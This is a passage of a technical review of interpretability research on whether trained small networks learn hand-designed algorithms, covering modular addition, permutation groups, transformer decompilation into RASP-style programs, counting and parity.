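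Tian proves that if a large solution is the product of a smaller solution and another factor, a path of zero loss connects the two, and weight decay then favours the smaller one. In the experiments, stronger weight decay shifted the networks towards fewer units per frequency, until it became so strong that all the weights collapsed to zero. But the theorem does not directly cover the nine-unit construction, because neither of that construction's factors solves the task alone. The paper also does not prove that such a path connects memorization to a smaller solution.

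Economy is probably only part of the explanation. With a modulus of 127, about ten of the 63 frequencies had six units, although one such frequency would have been enough. The free phases were also heavily concentrated at symmetric values. Weight decay cannot explain this pattern, because changing a phase alters neither the number of units nor the size of their weights.

The constructions for ReLU networks are less compact. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) sets every weight to a cosine with random phases and proves that the probability of a correct answer approaches 1 as the number of hidden units grows. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves a similar result for networks built from square waves, cosines or a combination. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) constructs ReLU weights that resemble those of the pizza algorithm.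 These proofs show that such networks can compute modular addition, but showing that trained weights match the constructions would need a separate test like Tian's.

### One algorithm or two?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. By this theorem, a number's remainders for smaller moduli can determine the number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

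A neuron with a wave-shaped response can test for a remainder. With a modulus of 66, a neuron of frequency 11 responds identically to all numbers with the same remainder modulo 6, a set called a coset. A prime modulus such as 59 has no useful cosets, but a neuron still responds similarly to numbers that are close together on its circle, which McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset.

One frequency alone barely separates the correct answer from the runner-up. With p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 on the clock's formula and the runner-up 0.994. But the runners-up differ from one frequency to another, and only the correct answer scores highest at all of them. McCracken and colleagues prove that a few randomly chosen frequencies, their number proportional to log p, are enough for a clear margin.

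The experiments covered clock transformers, pizza transformers and networks without attention. The number of frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of the modulus in all three. Replacing first-layer neurons with fitted waves did not reduce accuracy across a wide range of training settings. With a modulus of 66, networks tended to learn frequencies that correspond to exact cosets.

This is good evidence for a shared template, but the template is very general. It requires waves at several frequencies, each of which narrows down the answer. The formulas for the clock and the pizza both contain cos(w(a + b − c)), so both fit the template regardless of how the network computes a + b. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much detail should count as part of an algorithm.

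A more specific argument concerns the step where the two are supposed to differ. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, model the input to each first-layer neuron as

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

If the two phases are equal in every neuron, all the neurons of that frequency depend only on the midpoint of the two points, as in the pizza algorithm. If the phases are independent, the neurons together receive the coordinates of both points. The neurons don't receive a point at the angle of a + b in either case, whereas the clock algorithm would already have computed that point by this stage.

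They trained 703 networks of each of four types with p = 59. In transformers with either fixed or ordinary attention, the phases were usually close to equal. They also analyzed a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released. At the frequency they examined, two dimensions explained over 99% of the variation in the neurons' inputs, and the points filled a disc as they did for the pizza. They conclude that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

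Some of their other results make this conclusion look too strong. Gradient symmetricity still separated the two kinds of transformer fairly well, although their values overlapped. Networks with ordinary attention also had a few neurons with an extra term that depends directly on a + b. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe the attention in these networks as a weak nonlinearity. This suggests that attention performs some of the multiplication the clock requires.

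The experiment with isolated circles also suggests that the clock and pizza networks use different algorithms. When Zhong and colleagues left only one circle in the pizza network, its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between a and b. The clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. If the clock network had relied on midpoints alone, it should have had the same weakness.

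But a network's scores can be a poor guide to how it computed them. *Modular addition without black-boxes* examined a network with fixed attention, which cannot multiply its inputs in the way the clock requires. Its scores nevertheless fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's, with R² values of 0.98 and 0.86. The neurons turned out to respond weakly to a second circle at twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

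−cos(w(a − b)) cos(w(a + b − c)).

For 10 + 4 modulo 12, the pizza's signal is zero but −cos(w(a − b)) equals 1, so the extra term supplies the missing signal. Zhong and colleagues had noticed such additional circles but thought they contributed little to the final answers.

The same problem affects a more recent result. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with p = 31 under several learning rules and found a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 every time, far above the maximum of 0.6 that Zhong and colleagues set for the pizza. The paper also warns that the share of variance a formula explains can't identify the algorithm by itself, because the clock's formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial pizza scores, and the reverse is also true. Adding pizza terms to the clock's formula improved the fit by at most 0.0012 in the trained networks, compared with 0.19 for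 artificial pizza scores. The networks' outputs are therefore clearly clock-like, but both measures depend only on those outputs, and a pizza network with strong enough corrections might pass them too.

It is useful to distinguish the two formulas because they predict different errors when a researcher removes circles or adds noise. Trained transformers, however, seem to fall along a range between the two rather than into two separate types. Zhong and colleagues suggested that some networks might use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

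### The same dispute over permutations

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements and a way to undo each one. Another is S5, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two elements means doing one rearrangement after the other. In a standard version of the S5 task, *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026) trains networks on 40% of the 14,400 pairs of rearrangements and tests them on the rest.

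Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed in 2023 that networks learn a generalized clock. Mathematicians can represent each element g of a group by a matrix ρ(g), in such a way that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. The proposed algorithm looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c⁻¹).

For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2 cos(w(a + b − c)), which is the clock's score doubled.

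In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained the same kind of network and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. They found neurons that test individual facts about the combined rearrangement, such as whether it takes object 5 to place 1.

One of their examples does this with the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, which stand for places 1 to 5. Suppose the first rearrangement takes object 5 to place 2. The neuron then receives −2, the negative of place 2's number. If the second rearrangement takes whatever is in place 2 to place 1, the neuron also receives +2, and the total is zero. If it instead takes whatever is in place 4 to place 1, the neuron receives another −2, and the total is −4. A total of zero therefore means that object 5 ends up in place 1. ReLU also turns −4 into zero, so the network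 needs another neuron with the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of object and place, identify the combined rearrangement.

The rearrangements that pass such a test form a coset, so Stander and colleagues call these coset circuits. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which keeps the negative totals that ReLU discards, the networks remained perfectly accurate and their loss fell. Stander and colleagues argue that their account explains this result, which would be unexpected under the matrix account.

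In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both sides had described individual neurons correctly but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the network uses a small set of vectors, and multiplying by any of the matrices only reorders that set. For S5, the group of rearrangements of five objects, one such set has five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions, and each rearrangement reorders them differently. A complete circuit has a neuron for every ordered pair of these vectors, 25 in total.

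This explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of S5 much more often than another. The less common one needs a set of at least ten vectors, so its circuit needs 100 neurons. As in Tian's networks, training more often produces the solution that needs fewer units.

To test the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy from a network's weights. Running the network on every input would give the exact accuracy, so the program counts as evidence of understanding only if it's faster. Across 100 networks trained on S5, the program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every input. It guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no guarantee for about half. Many of the networks without a guarantee departed from the explanation in ways the researchers could identify, and the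 researchers claim to understand only about half of the networks they trained.

A similar program based on cosets guaranteed 0% for every network. A better translation of the coset account into a program might raise that figure, so Wu and colleagues do not treat the result as a refutation. They also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction as before. Passing these interventions is therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although failing them could have been strong evidence against it.

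McCracken and colleagues conjecture that one abstract algorithm, based on approximate cosets, covers all finite groups, and they cite the coset circuits as support. The networks that Wu and colleagues examined all had neurons that respond to cosets, including the half of the networks that they could not explain. But McCracken and colleagues tested only modular addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for permutations, so their work leaves the conjecture untested for other groups.

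## Short programs recovered from trained transformers

Modular addition always has two inputs, but tasks such as copying and sorting can have inputs of any length. This allows an extra test of whether a trained network runs a short program. If it does, it should keep working on inputs longer than any it saw in training. This ability, called length generalization, has become the main clue that a transformer may contain a program an engineer would recognize.

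### A conjecture about longer inputs

Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, conjectured that a transformer trained from scratch is likely to generalize to longer inputs under three conditions:

- One setting of the weights can do the task at every length.
- A short program in RASP-L, a restricted dialect of RASP, describes that solution.
- The training data are varied enough that no shorter RASP-L program fits them and then fails on longer inputs.

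RASP-L leaves out operations that a transformer could represent but would struggle to learn. For example, a program may compare two positions or move one step along the string, but it may not divide a position by two. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) likewise calls the original RASP too expressive, because its programs can combine positions in ways that real transformers cannot.

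Zhou and colleagues wrote short programs for counting up from one number to another, finding the most frequent token, copying a string without repeated tokens, and sorting. They found none for copying strings with repeats, adding decimal numbers, or computing parity. Trained transformers generalized well to longer inputs on the tasks with short programs and poorly on the others. For example, transformers trained to count on sequences of up to 60 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150.

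Earlier studies had already found addition and parity hard, so this split is not a very demanding test. The researchers made a better test by altering the tasks. Addition has a much shorter program if the network writes the lowest digit first and a marker labels the place of each digit. Most networks trained this way on numbers of more than 40 digits could then add 50-digit numbers, even with the longest possible chain of carries. For finding the most frequent token, the researchers instead made the program longer by having the network write out intermediate steps. Generalization got worse, as the conjecture predicts.

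*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proved a version of the conjecture for an idealized learner. For each n, this learner picks a transformer that is correct on every input up to length n/2, while keeping a measure of complexity close to its minimum. For a broad class of tasks, including many with programs in the counting dialect C-RASP, the chosen transformer is also correct up to length n once n is large enough. The limit on complexity leaves only finitely many possible underlying algorithms, and longer training inputs eventually rule out the wrong ones.

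Unlike this learner, gradient descent sees only a sample of inputs, and ordinary training lacks the explicit penalty on attention between distant positions that the proof uses. "Large enough" could also mean very large. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* suggests that a transformer may need an astronomically large sample to generalize on some C-RASP tasks.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a task is easy to learn because a short program can solve it. The paper predicts that a large transformer with random weights will mix many computations chaotically, at least until one of them improves performance enough for training to build on it.

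Zhou and colleagues tested whether their counting networks follow the intended rule by giving them a start and an end number followed by random numbers instead of a correct count. The networks almost always added one to whatever number came last, as the rule requires. They were less reliable at stopping, especially when trained on short sequences. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the trained weights resemble the compiled program.

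This is good evidence about the rule the networks follow, but it concerns only inputs and outputs. A network could sort by computing each number's final position, or by repeatedly finding the next larger number. Both methods work at every length, so length generalization doesn't show which one a network uses.

### Rewriting a network as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang and colleagues extracted programs from trained transformers. The programs are written in D-RASP (Decompiled RASP), which replaces RASP's all-or-nothing selectors with softmax attention. Each program starts with two variables, which are one-hot vectors for the token and the position.

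The translation works by multiplying out the network's matrices. At position i, the residual stream starts as E tᵢ + P pᵢ, where tᵢ and pᵢ are the one-hot vectors and E and P are the embedding matrices. If W is a head's combined query-key matrix, the score between positions i and j is

(E tᵢ + P pᵢ)ᵀ W (E tⱼ + P pⱼ),

which expands to

tᵢᵀ(EᵀWE)tⱼ + tᵢᵀ(EᵀWP)pⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀWE)tⱼ + pᵢᵀ(PᵀWP)pⱼ.

Each bracket is a table that a person can read. EᵀWE has a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, so one entry might give how strongly a 4 attends to a 9. The tables do not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, so rotating the stream leaves all four unchanged. This removes one of the symmetries that make raw weights hard to compare.

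The translation makes one assumption, that a linear operation can replace layer normalization. Layer normalization is not linear because it divides each vector by its own standard deviation. Huang and colleagues replace that divisor with a constant and check whether the network still behaves nearly the same. The translation is exact if this replacement is exact.

Programs of this kind can be very long because every path through the attention heads gets its own variable. With four heads per layer, the number of variables grows tenfold at each layer. A one-layer network becomes a 56-line program, and a four-layer network becomes a program of 16,201,616 lines.

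How much of the program the researchers can remove indicates whether the network's method is simple. Finding a program is not enough, because every transformer that satisfies the assumption has one. The researchers put an adjustable gate on each connection and replace the signal through a closed gate with a learned constant. Gradient descent then closes as many gates as it can while keeping the outputs close to the original network's. They prune whole components first and then individual paths, so the computer never has to write out all 16 million lines.

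Finally, the researchers try to replace each remaining table with a named primitive, such as "the key equals the query" or "the key is one position before the query". They do the same for the feed-forward layers, with primitives such as "keep only the largest entry". If no primitive fits a table, they simplify and round its entries, and a person interprets the result.

They count decompilation as successful if the program and the network agree on at least 90% of inputs. The two agree on an input only if they make the same prediction at every position that counted in training, so one different token in a long output is a mismatch.

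### Which networks became short programs

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers with one, two or four layers on inputs of length up to 50, then tested them on lengths up to 150. For each task, they tried many settings and kept the network that generalized best. In the table, a network counts as generalizing if it was at least 90% accurate on lengths 101 to 150.

| Tasks | Generalized | Generalized and decompiled | Did not generalize | Did not generalize but decompiled |
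|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| 17 formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

(A formal language is a set of strings defined by a rule, such as correctly nested brackets. The networks had to say which tokens could come next.)

The largest reduction was for finding the most frequent token. The one-layer and four-layer networks reduced to the same three-line program, which counts how many times each token appears and chooses the one with the highest count.

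The link between generalization and decompilation is less consistent across random seeds. For each of the eight algorithmic tasks, the researchers trained ten networks that differed only in their seed. Of these 80 networks, 56 generalized and 56 were successfully decompiled, but at least three networks in each group were not in the other.

The same experiment gives reason for caution about the conjecture, because only one of the ten counting networks generalized even though counting has a short program. A short program may make generalization possible, but the settings and the seed still matter a great deal.

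Networks that decompiled successfully often yielded similar programs. All ten networks for the most-frequent-token task yielded the same program, even though pruning had left them with seven different sets of connections. The seven copying networks that decompiled yielded three different programs.

### Copying, sorting and counting compared with human versions

For copying a string without repeats, the core of the recovered program is, in simplified notation:

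```
s1 = select(query=pos, key=pos, key == query - 1)
a1 = aggregate(s1, token)
s2 = select(query=token, key=a1, key == query)
a2 = aggregate(s2, token)
```

The first two lines store, at each position, the token that came just before it. For the input 14, 23, 6, 9, between a beginning marker (BOS) and a separator (SEP), this gives:

| Token | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 | SEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token before it (`a1`) | BOS | 14 | 23 | 6 | 9 |

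If the network has just written 23, the third line finds a position where `a1` is 23, and the fourth line copies the token there, which is 6. Special behaviour at the separator starts the copy with 14, and a constant bias toward the end marker stops it after 9.

The program by Zhou and colleagues also looks for an earlier copy of the current token and writes the token that followed it. But it uses three attention steps, which shift the string by one place, find the position of the match, and fetch the token at that position. The trained network has only two layers and fetches the token directly. The two programs therefore match if both are described as "find the current token's earlier copy and write what followed it", but not if the matching position counts as a separate variable.

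This match is weak evidence of rediscovery because Zhou and colleagues based their copying routine on induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had already reported in trained transformers in 2022. The result shows that a known mechanism recurs and that an automatic method can find it.

Zhou and colleagues' sorting program is a single line that picks the smallest number in the list that is larger than the last one written. For the list 10, 15, 4, 9, a network that has just written 4 should choose 9 from 9, 10 and 15.

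They also describe how one attention head can make such a choice. For an alphabet of V numbers, their method gives key k and query q a score of

2V · [k > q] − k,

where the bracket is 1 if k is larger than q and 0 otherwise. If V is 20 and q is 4, then 9 scores 31, 10 scores 30 and 15 scores 25, while 4 itself scores −4. The score is highest for the next larger number, falls gradually after that, and is far lower for numbers that are not larger than q.

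The trained network's table has much the same shape. According to Huang and colleagues, its entries are largest when the key is slightly larger than the query, and then fall off. The main difference is that the hand-built head multiplies its scores by a huge factor, so that softmax selects a single number. Without that factor, the scores above would give 9 only 73% of the attention and 10 most of the rest. The trained head also spreads its attention over several numbers, and a feed-forward layer then picks out the one with the most weight.

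The human-written program and the trained network also stop differently. The program returns a default value when no larger number is left. In the trained network, attention spreads over the whole input, and the feed-forward layer turns that pattern into an end marker.

Whether training finds an engineer's solution can depend on which solution is used for comparison. An engineer's program from 2023 already used this network's algorithm and a score table of roughly the same form. Tracr's sorting program, which computes a target position for every number, would not have matched. It fills every place in the list at once, whereas this network writes one number at a time and can use its last output to keep track of where it is.

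The recovered counting program and the one written by Zhou and colleagues both add one to the last number, but they have different stopping rules. Zhou and colleagues' program stops when the last number equals the end number in the prompt, while the recovered program stops when its context contains no larger number. The two rules agree on every correct count, but a test could distinguish them. If the prompt asks for a count from 2 to 5 and someone inserts a 9 before the 5, Zhou and colleagues' program stops at the 5 and the recovered program does not.

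### How much the recovered programs establish

Flexible alignment maps can make almost any program fit a network. Decompilation avoids the worst of this problem because the translation uses the network's own weights to determine which activations represent which variable, rather than leaving researchers free to choose. Pruning then tests whether the remaining parts are enough to reproduce the network's behaviour.

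The recovered program could still include adjustments that the original network never made. Pruning tunes its constants to help the shortened program imitate the network, and the researchers retrain the feed-forward parts when they split them into simpler, single-variable functions. Interchange interventions on the recovered variables would be a useful further check.

A short program may also put most of the computation in one line without explaining it. One of the formal languages consists of strings with an even number of "a"s. The recovered program finds where the string began, then applies an unnamed function to the start and current positions to decide whether the string can end at the current position. That function works out whether the distance is even, but the program doesn't show how. Across the published programs, named primitives replaced only 34% of the attention tables, 30%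 of the output tables and 19% of the feed-forward operations. People had to interpret the rest from pictures of the tables or sample inputs and outputs.

Three of the nine decompiled languages need only very simple programs. For the language of strings made only of 1s, the program always gives the same output. For two others, the program looks up the possible next tokens from the current token and uses no attention.

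The program for brackets nested up to four deep attends equally to all tokens so far, which gives the fractions of opening brackets, closing brackets and BOS tokens. There is exactly one BOS token, so its fraction is the share of a single token. The network allows another opening bracket only while the fraction of opening brackets exceeds the fraction of closing brackets by less than four times the BOS fraction. The networks for depths 2 and 12 do something similar but weight the two kinds of bracket unequally, which fits the varied attention patterns that Wen and colleagues found.

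Huang and colleagues say they chose the 90% threshold by common sense. Two of their published programs fall below it once primitives replace the learned tables, with agreement dropping from 92% to 80% in one and from 94% to 86% in the other. The test inputs are also random, so a program could pass and still be wrong on rare inputs that would show the transformer uses a different method.

Failure to decompile is harder to interpret than success. The networks for bracket depths 2, 4 and 12 could be decompiled, but the one for depth 3 could not, although it was perfectly accurate at every length tested. Depth 3 presumably has a simple solution too. This network failed the layer-normalization check, as did the other four that generalized on a formal language but could not be decompiled. These five networks may run short programs that D-RASP cannot express without a non-linear normalization step,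 or something more complicated.

Networks that fail to generalize are hard to decompile partly because of the test itself. The program has to match the network on lengths up to 150, including lengths at which the network's answers are mostly wrong and perhaps erratic. Huang and colleagues examined six networks that were nearly perfect up to length 50 but did badly on the longest inputs. When they compared outputs only up to length 50, they could decompile three of the six. So a network can use a fairly simple method within its training range and still fail beyond it. They still could not decompile the other three, which is better evidence that those networks' methods are complicated.

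The method a network uses can also change after it has learned the task. In one run, a network learned to copy strings in which tokens could repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens could not. At step 3,300, it matched the two tokens of a pair separately and added the scores. The final network instead used a feed-forward layer to combine three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. Both versions were almost perfect on the longest inputs, so accuracy did not reveal the change.

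All of these networks were small, and each learned one formal task. Huang and colleagues think a whole language model is unlikely to amount to a short program, though it might contain short programs for particular jobs. Their strongest conclusion is that, under favourable settings, training can produce networks whose behaviour a short program mostly reproduces.

### Two ways to count tokens

Decompilation starts with a trained network and looks for a program. Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024), in *Counting in Small Transformers*, also constructed weights by hand and compared them with what training produced. Their task was the histogram, in which the model reports, for each token in a string, how often that token occurs. For A, B, D, D, B, B, the answer is 1, 3, 2, 2, 3, 3.

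They identified two strategies. Relation-based counting uses attention to compare tokens. In one construction, without softmax, each letter has its own direction and the BOS embedding is the sum of all the letter embeddings. Each letter attends with weight 1 to its own copies and to BOS, and ignores everything else. If the alphabet has T letters and the current letter occurs c times, reading the result along the BOS direction gives

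T + c + 1.

With four letters in the alphabet, this number is 6 for the A in the example, 7 for the Ds and 8 for the Bs. Because a single number encodes the whole answer, the feed-forward layer needs only one hidden unit.

Inventory-based counting tallies every letter, then selects the tally for the letter at the current position. Attention doesn't need to compare letters. It can average all the letter embeddings and add the result to each position's own embedding. At a B in the example, the coordinates are then 1/6 for A, 1 + 3/6 for B and 2/6 for D. A hidden unit for each letter can subtract 1 from that letter's coordinate and set negative results to zero. Only the unit for B stays active, at 3/6, and multiplying by the length of the string gives 3. This method requires one hidden unit for every letter in the alphabet.

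The architecture determines which strategy is available. In each of these constructions, the embeddings have at least as many dimensions as there are letters.

| How the network mixes tokens | Hidden units in the construction |
|---|---|
| Attention with a BOS token, with or without softmax | 1 |
| Attention without softmax or a BOS token | 1 |
| Attention with softmax but no BOS token | One per letter |
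| Fixed mixing that ignores the tokens | One per letter |

Without a BOS token, softmax makes counting difficult because the attention weights on the letters must sum to one. Any direction that all the letters share gets a total weight of one whatever the counts are, so it carries no information about them. A BOS token solves this because it takes some of the attention weight but isn't counted.

Behrens and colleagues trained networks on strings of ten tokens from an alphabet of 32, varying the width of the embeddings and of the feed-forward layer. The results largely matched the constructions. Networks with softmax and BOS came close to 100% accuracy when the embeddings had more than 32 dimensions, even with very few hidden units. Without BOS, softmax networks approached that accuracy only when the feed-forward layer also had more than 32 hidden units.

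Agreement about size is only indirect evidence of mechanism, so the researchers also looked inside one of the best networks with softmax and BOS, which had two hidden units and 99.9% accuracy. Each token's attention to BOS depended on how often the token occurred. They then varied the BOS contribution to the feed-forward layer's input, which gives better evidence than an attention map alone. The predicted count changed with that contribution, and the other letters in the mixture made no difference.

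The weights did not equal those of the construction, however. In the construction described above, a token attends to its own copies and ignores other letters. The trained network did the reverse, giving less attention to copies than to other letters. Both patterns can encode the count. If BOS has weight 1, each copy has weight s and each other letter has weight r, the share of attention that goes to BOS in a string of length L is

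1 / (1 + cs + (L − c)r).

This share changes with c whenever s and r differ. With s = 1 and r = 0, it is 1/(1 + c), much like the quantity Tracr uses to count. If r is not zero, the share also depends on the length of the string. This doesn't matter when every string has ten tokens, but a network that relied on the share would need a correction to work at other lengths. The trained network uses the same strategy as the engineer and also gives BOS a special role, but its version may be less general.

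### Following a chain of lookups

An induction head finds the previous occurrence of the current token and moves to the token after it. The k-hop task repeats this lookup k times. In the string b, d, a, b, c, a, the last token is "a". The earlier "a" is followed by "b", so one hop leads to that "b". The previous "b" is followed by "d", so a second hop leads to "d".

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth*, constructed a transformer that follows k hops with far fewer layers than the obvious design, which would use one per hop. Once every position has a pointer to where one hop leads, it can copy the pointer stored there to get a pointer to where two hops lead. Doing the same with the two-hop pointers gives four hops, then eight. The number of layers therefore grows with the logarithm of k, and doubling the number of hops adds only one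 layer.

Their trained transformers showed a similar relationship between depth and the number of hops they could follow. The researchers also found heads whose attention patterns closely matched the pointers in the construction. This is more specific than a match in depth alone, because each pattern corresponds to a particular intermediate result. But like any comparison of attention patterns, it doesn't test what information the heads pass on. A stronger test would be to swap a two-hop pointer between runs and check whether the answer moves to the predicted token.

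### Methods that build the program in

Recovering a program is much easier when the network is sure to contain one. William Baker's *Inverse Tracr* (2023) and Thurnherr and Riesen's *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers* (2024) try to recover RASP programs from networks that Tracr compiled. Tracr can generate as many pairs of programs and weights as needed, so researchers can train another neural network to translate the weights back into code.

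Such a decompiler only has to reverse Tracr's compilation, so it can rely on Tracr's separate coordinates and nearly all-or-nothing attention, which ordinary training does not reliably produce. Success on compiled weights therefore shows that the decompiler has learned Tracr's conventions, but not whether a trained network contains a program.

In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained transformers with gradient descent. As *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* explains, they allowed only weights that correspond to valid RASP programs, with categorical variables and hard attention. Later projects, including the Discrete Transformer, also train modified architectures that are easier to turn into code.

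A network trained this way can be converted into a program without pruning or a 90% threshold. What the program does is still informative, because training could have produced many others, and it may or may not match what an engineer would write. But the restrictions guarantee that a program can be recovered, so recovering one is not evidence that an unrestricted transformer would have learned anything similar.

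## Hand-built solutions that training does not find

For some tasks, researchers have written a correct network by hand, trained many networks of the same kind, and never got the hand-built solution back. The conclusion that training will find such a construction needs four premises:

1. Some setting of the weights computes the function correctly on every input.
2. That setting is a minimum of the loss used in training.
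3. Gradient descent can reach the minimum from ordinary starting weights.
4. No easier solution fits the training data as well.

The construction establishes only the first, that the function is expressible, and there are tasks on which each of the others seems to fail.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compares the predictions of seven theories with what small transformers learned on 19 tasks. One theory, which treats a transformer as a set of machines that exchange messages, predicts that 17 of the tasks are easy and two are hard. The transformers learned only 8 of the 17, even though one successful run out of many counted as learning the task, and they failed on both of the hard ones. Across all seven theories, predictions that a task would be hard were much more reliable than predictions that it would be easy.

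### A correct counter that is not a minimum of the loss

In the language aⁿbⁿ, every string is a run of a's followed by equally many b's, such as aaabbb. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024), in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, built a network by hand that predicts the next symbol of these strings perfectly. It is an LSTM, which reads one symbol at a time and updates a memory c:

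cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ.

The gates f and i lie between 0 and 1, and g lies between −1 and 1. The hand-set weights hold both gates at 1 and set g to +1 for an "a" and −1 for a "b". On aaabbb the memory therefore runs through 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, and the string must end when the memory reaches 0.

A gate is a sigmoid function, which approaches 1 but never reaches it, so Lan and colleagues used weights of 127 to get close enough. With smaller weights, the stored count would decay. If the forget gate f had an input of 5, its value would be about 0.9933, and the count would shrink by 13% over 21 steps and 39% over 73.

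They then trained LSTMs of the same size in 3,360 configurations. The best one was trained on strings with up to 21 a's and handled every string with up to 72. At 73 it began to accept strings with one b too few. The hand-built network is correct for every n.

Judging by the losses, the trained network's failure was probably not bad luck. The table gives the lowest training loss that Lan and colleagues found near each network. L1 adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and L2 adds one proportional to the sum of their squares.

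| Objective | Near the hand-built network | Near the best trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy alone | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| Cross-entropy + L1 (strength 0.1) | 250 | 16.7 |
| Cross-entropy + L2 (strength 0.1) | 37,200 | 42.3 |
| Description length | 3,920 | 5,880 |

Cross-entropy, the usual penalty on predicted probabilities, gives the hand-built network no advantage, and another trained network reached a cross-entropy of 0.357 with worse accuracy. This is because the hand-built network outputs the true probabilities, while the loss is lowest when predictions match the frequencies in the training sample. Suppose a string ends at some point with probability 0.3, but 32 of the 100 training strings end there. Predicting 0.32 gives an average loss of 0.6269, and predicting the true 0.30 gives 0.6278.

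L1 and L2 penalties make the problem far worse, since a single weight of 127 adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. The hand-built weights can't be a minimum under either penalty, because the gates are so close to 1 that slightly smaller weights would lower the penalty while barely changing the predictions or the cross-entropy.

Description length is the number of bits needed to write down the network plus the number needed to encode the data with its predictions. Lan and colleagues write each weight as a fraction and count the bits needed to encode its digits. Under their scheme 127 takes about 19 bits, while 0.358, which is 179/500, takes about 37. The large round numbers that an engineer likes therefore take fewer bits than the finely tuned numbers of a trained network.

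With description length as the objective, the hand-built network was the lowest point in the plotted region. That region is only a two-dimensional slice through a space of about a hundred dimensions. Such a slice can reveal a better point nearby but can't rule out better points elsewhere, so the evidence against L1 and L2 is firmer than the evidence for description length.

The objective also changes in jumps as the weights change, so gradient descent can't use it. Earlier work by some of the same researchers used evolutionary search instead and found networks that are correct on strings of any length. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* addresses the theory of such objectives for transformers and acknowledges a gap between that theory and practical objectives.

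### Parity: a solution that small changes destroy

A parity network determines whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a two-layer transformer that does this for strings of any length. Let k be the number of 1s and n the number of tokens, including a marker at position 0.

In the first layer, a head attends evenly to all the tokens, which gives k/n. The feed-forward layer at position i then computes

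(1/n) [max(0, k − i − 1) − 2 max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)],

which is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else. So the network has turned the count into a mark at one position, and it only has to find out whether that position is odd or even. In the second layer, one head favours odd positions and another favours even ones. The network subtracts the second head's average from the first's, and the result is positive when k is odd.

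For the string 011, n is 4 and k is 2. The mark is at position 2, which is even, and the output is −0.095 with a moderate attention strength. The position code helps a good deal because it includes a coordinate that alternates between +1 and −1, so an engineer who chooses that code has already solved part of the problem.

Chiang and Cholak's implementation was perfect on random strings of up to 1,000 symbols. But the size of the output shrinks as 1/n² (for even n), so with 100 tokens it is about 0.00015. Layer normalization can correct this, because dividing a tiny vector by its standard deviation brings it back to normal size.

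Transformers can therefore express parity, and *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) gives another construction, with three layers. Yet Chiang and Cholak found that transformers could not learn parity in practice. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, Hahn and Rofin (2024) report that small changes to one particular weight in the 2022 construction sharply raised its loss. They argue that every transformer that computes parity must be fragile in this way.

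The argument starts from average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in an input that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits it is n, since every flip changes the answer. For the majority function, which returns 1 when more than half the bits are 1s, it grows only as √n. For a function that returns the first bit, it is 1.

An attention layer averages over many positions, so flipping one bit of an n-bit input usually changes the result by order 1/n. To turn a difference this small into the opposite answer, a transformer needs either very large weights or a layer normalization step that divides by a very small number. That division is unstable because a slight change to the weights can change the divisor by a large factor.

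Hahn and Rofin make this precise by asking how much the outputs change, in mean squared terms, after a random change Δ to the weights:

E (T(x; θ + Δ) − T(x; θ))².

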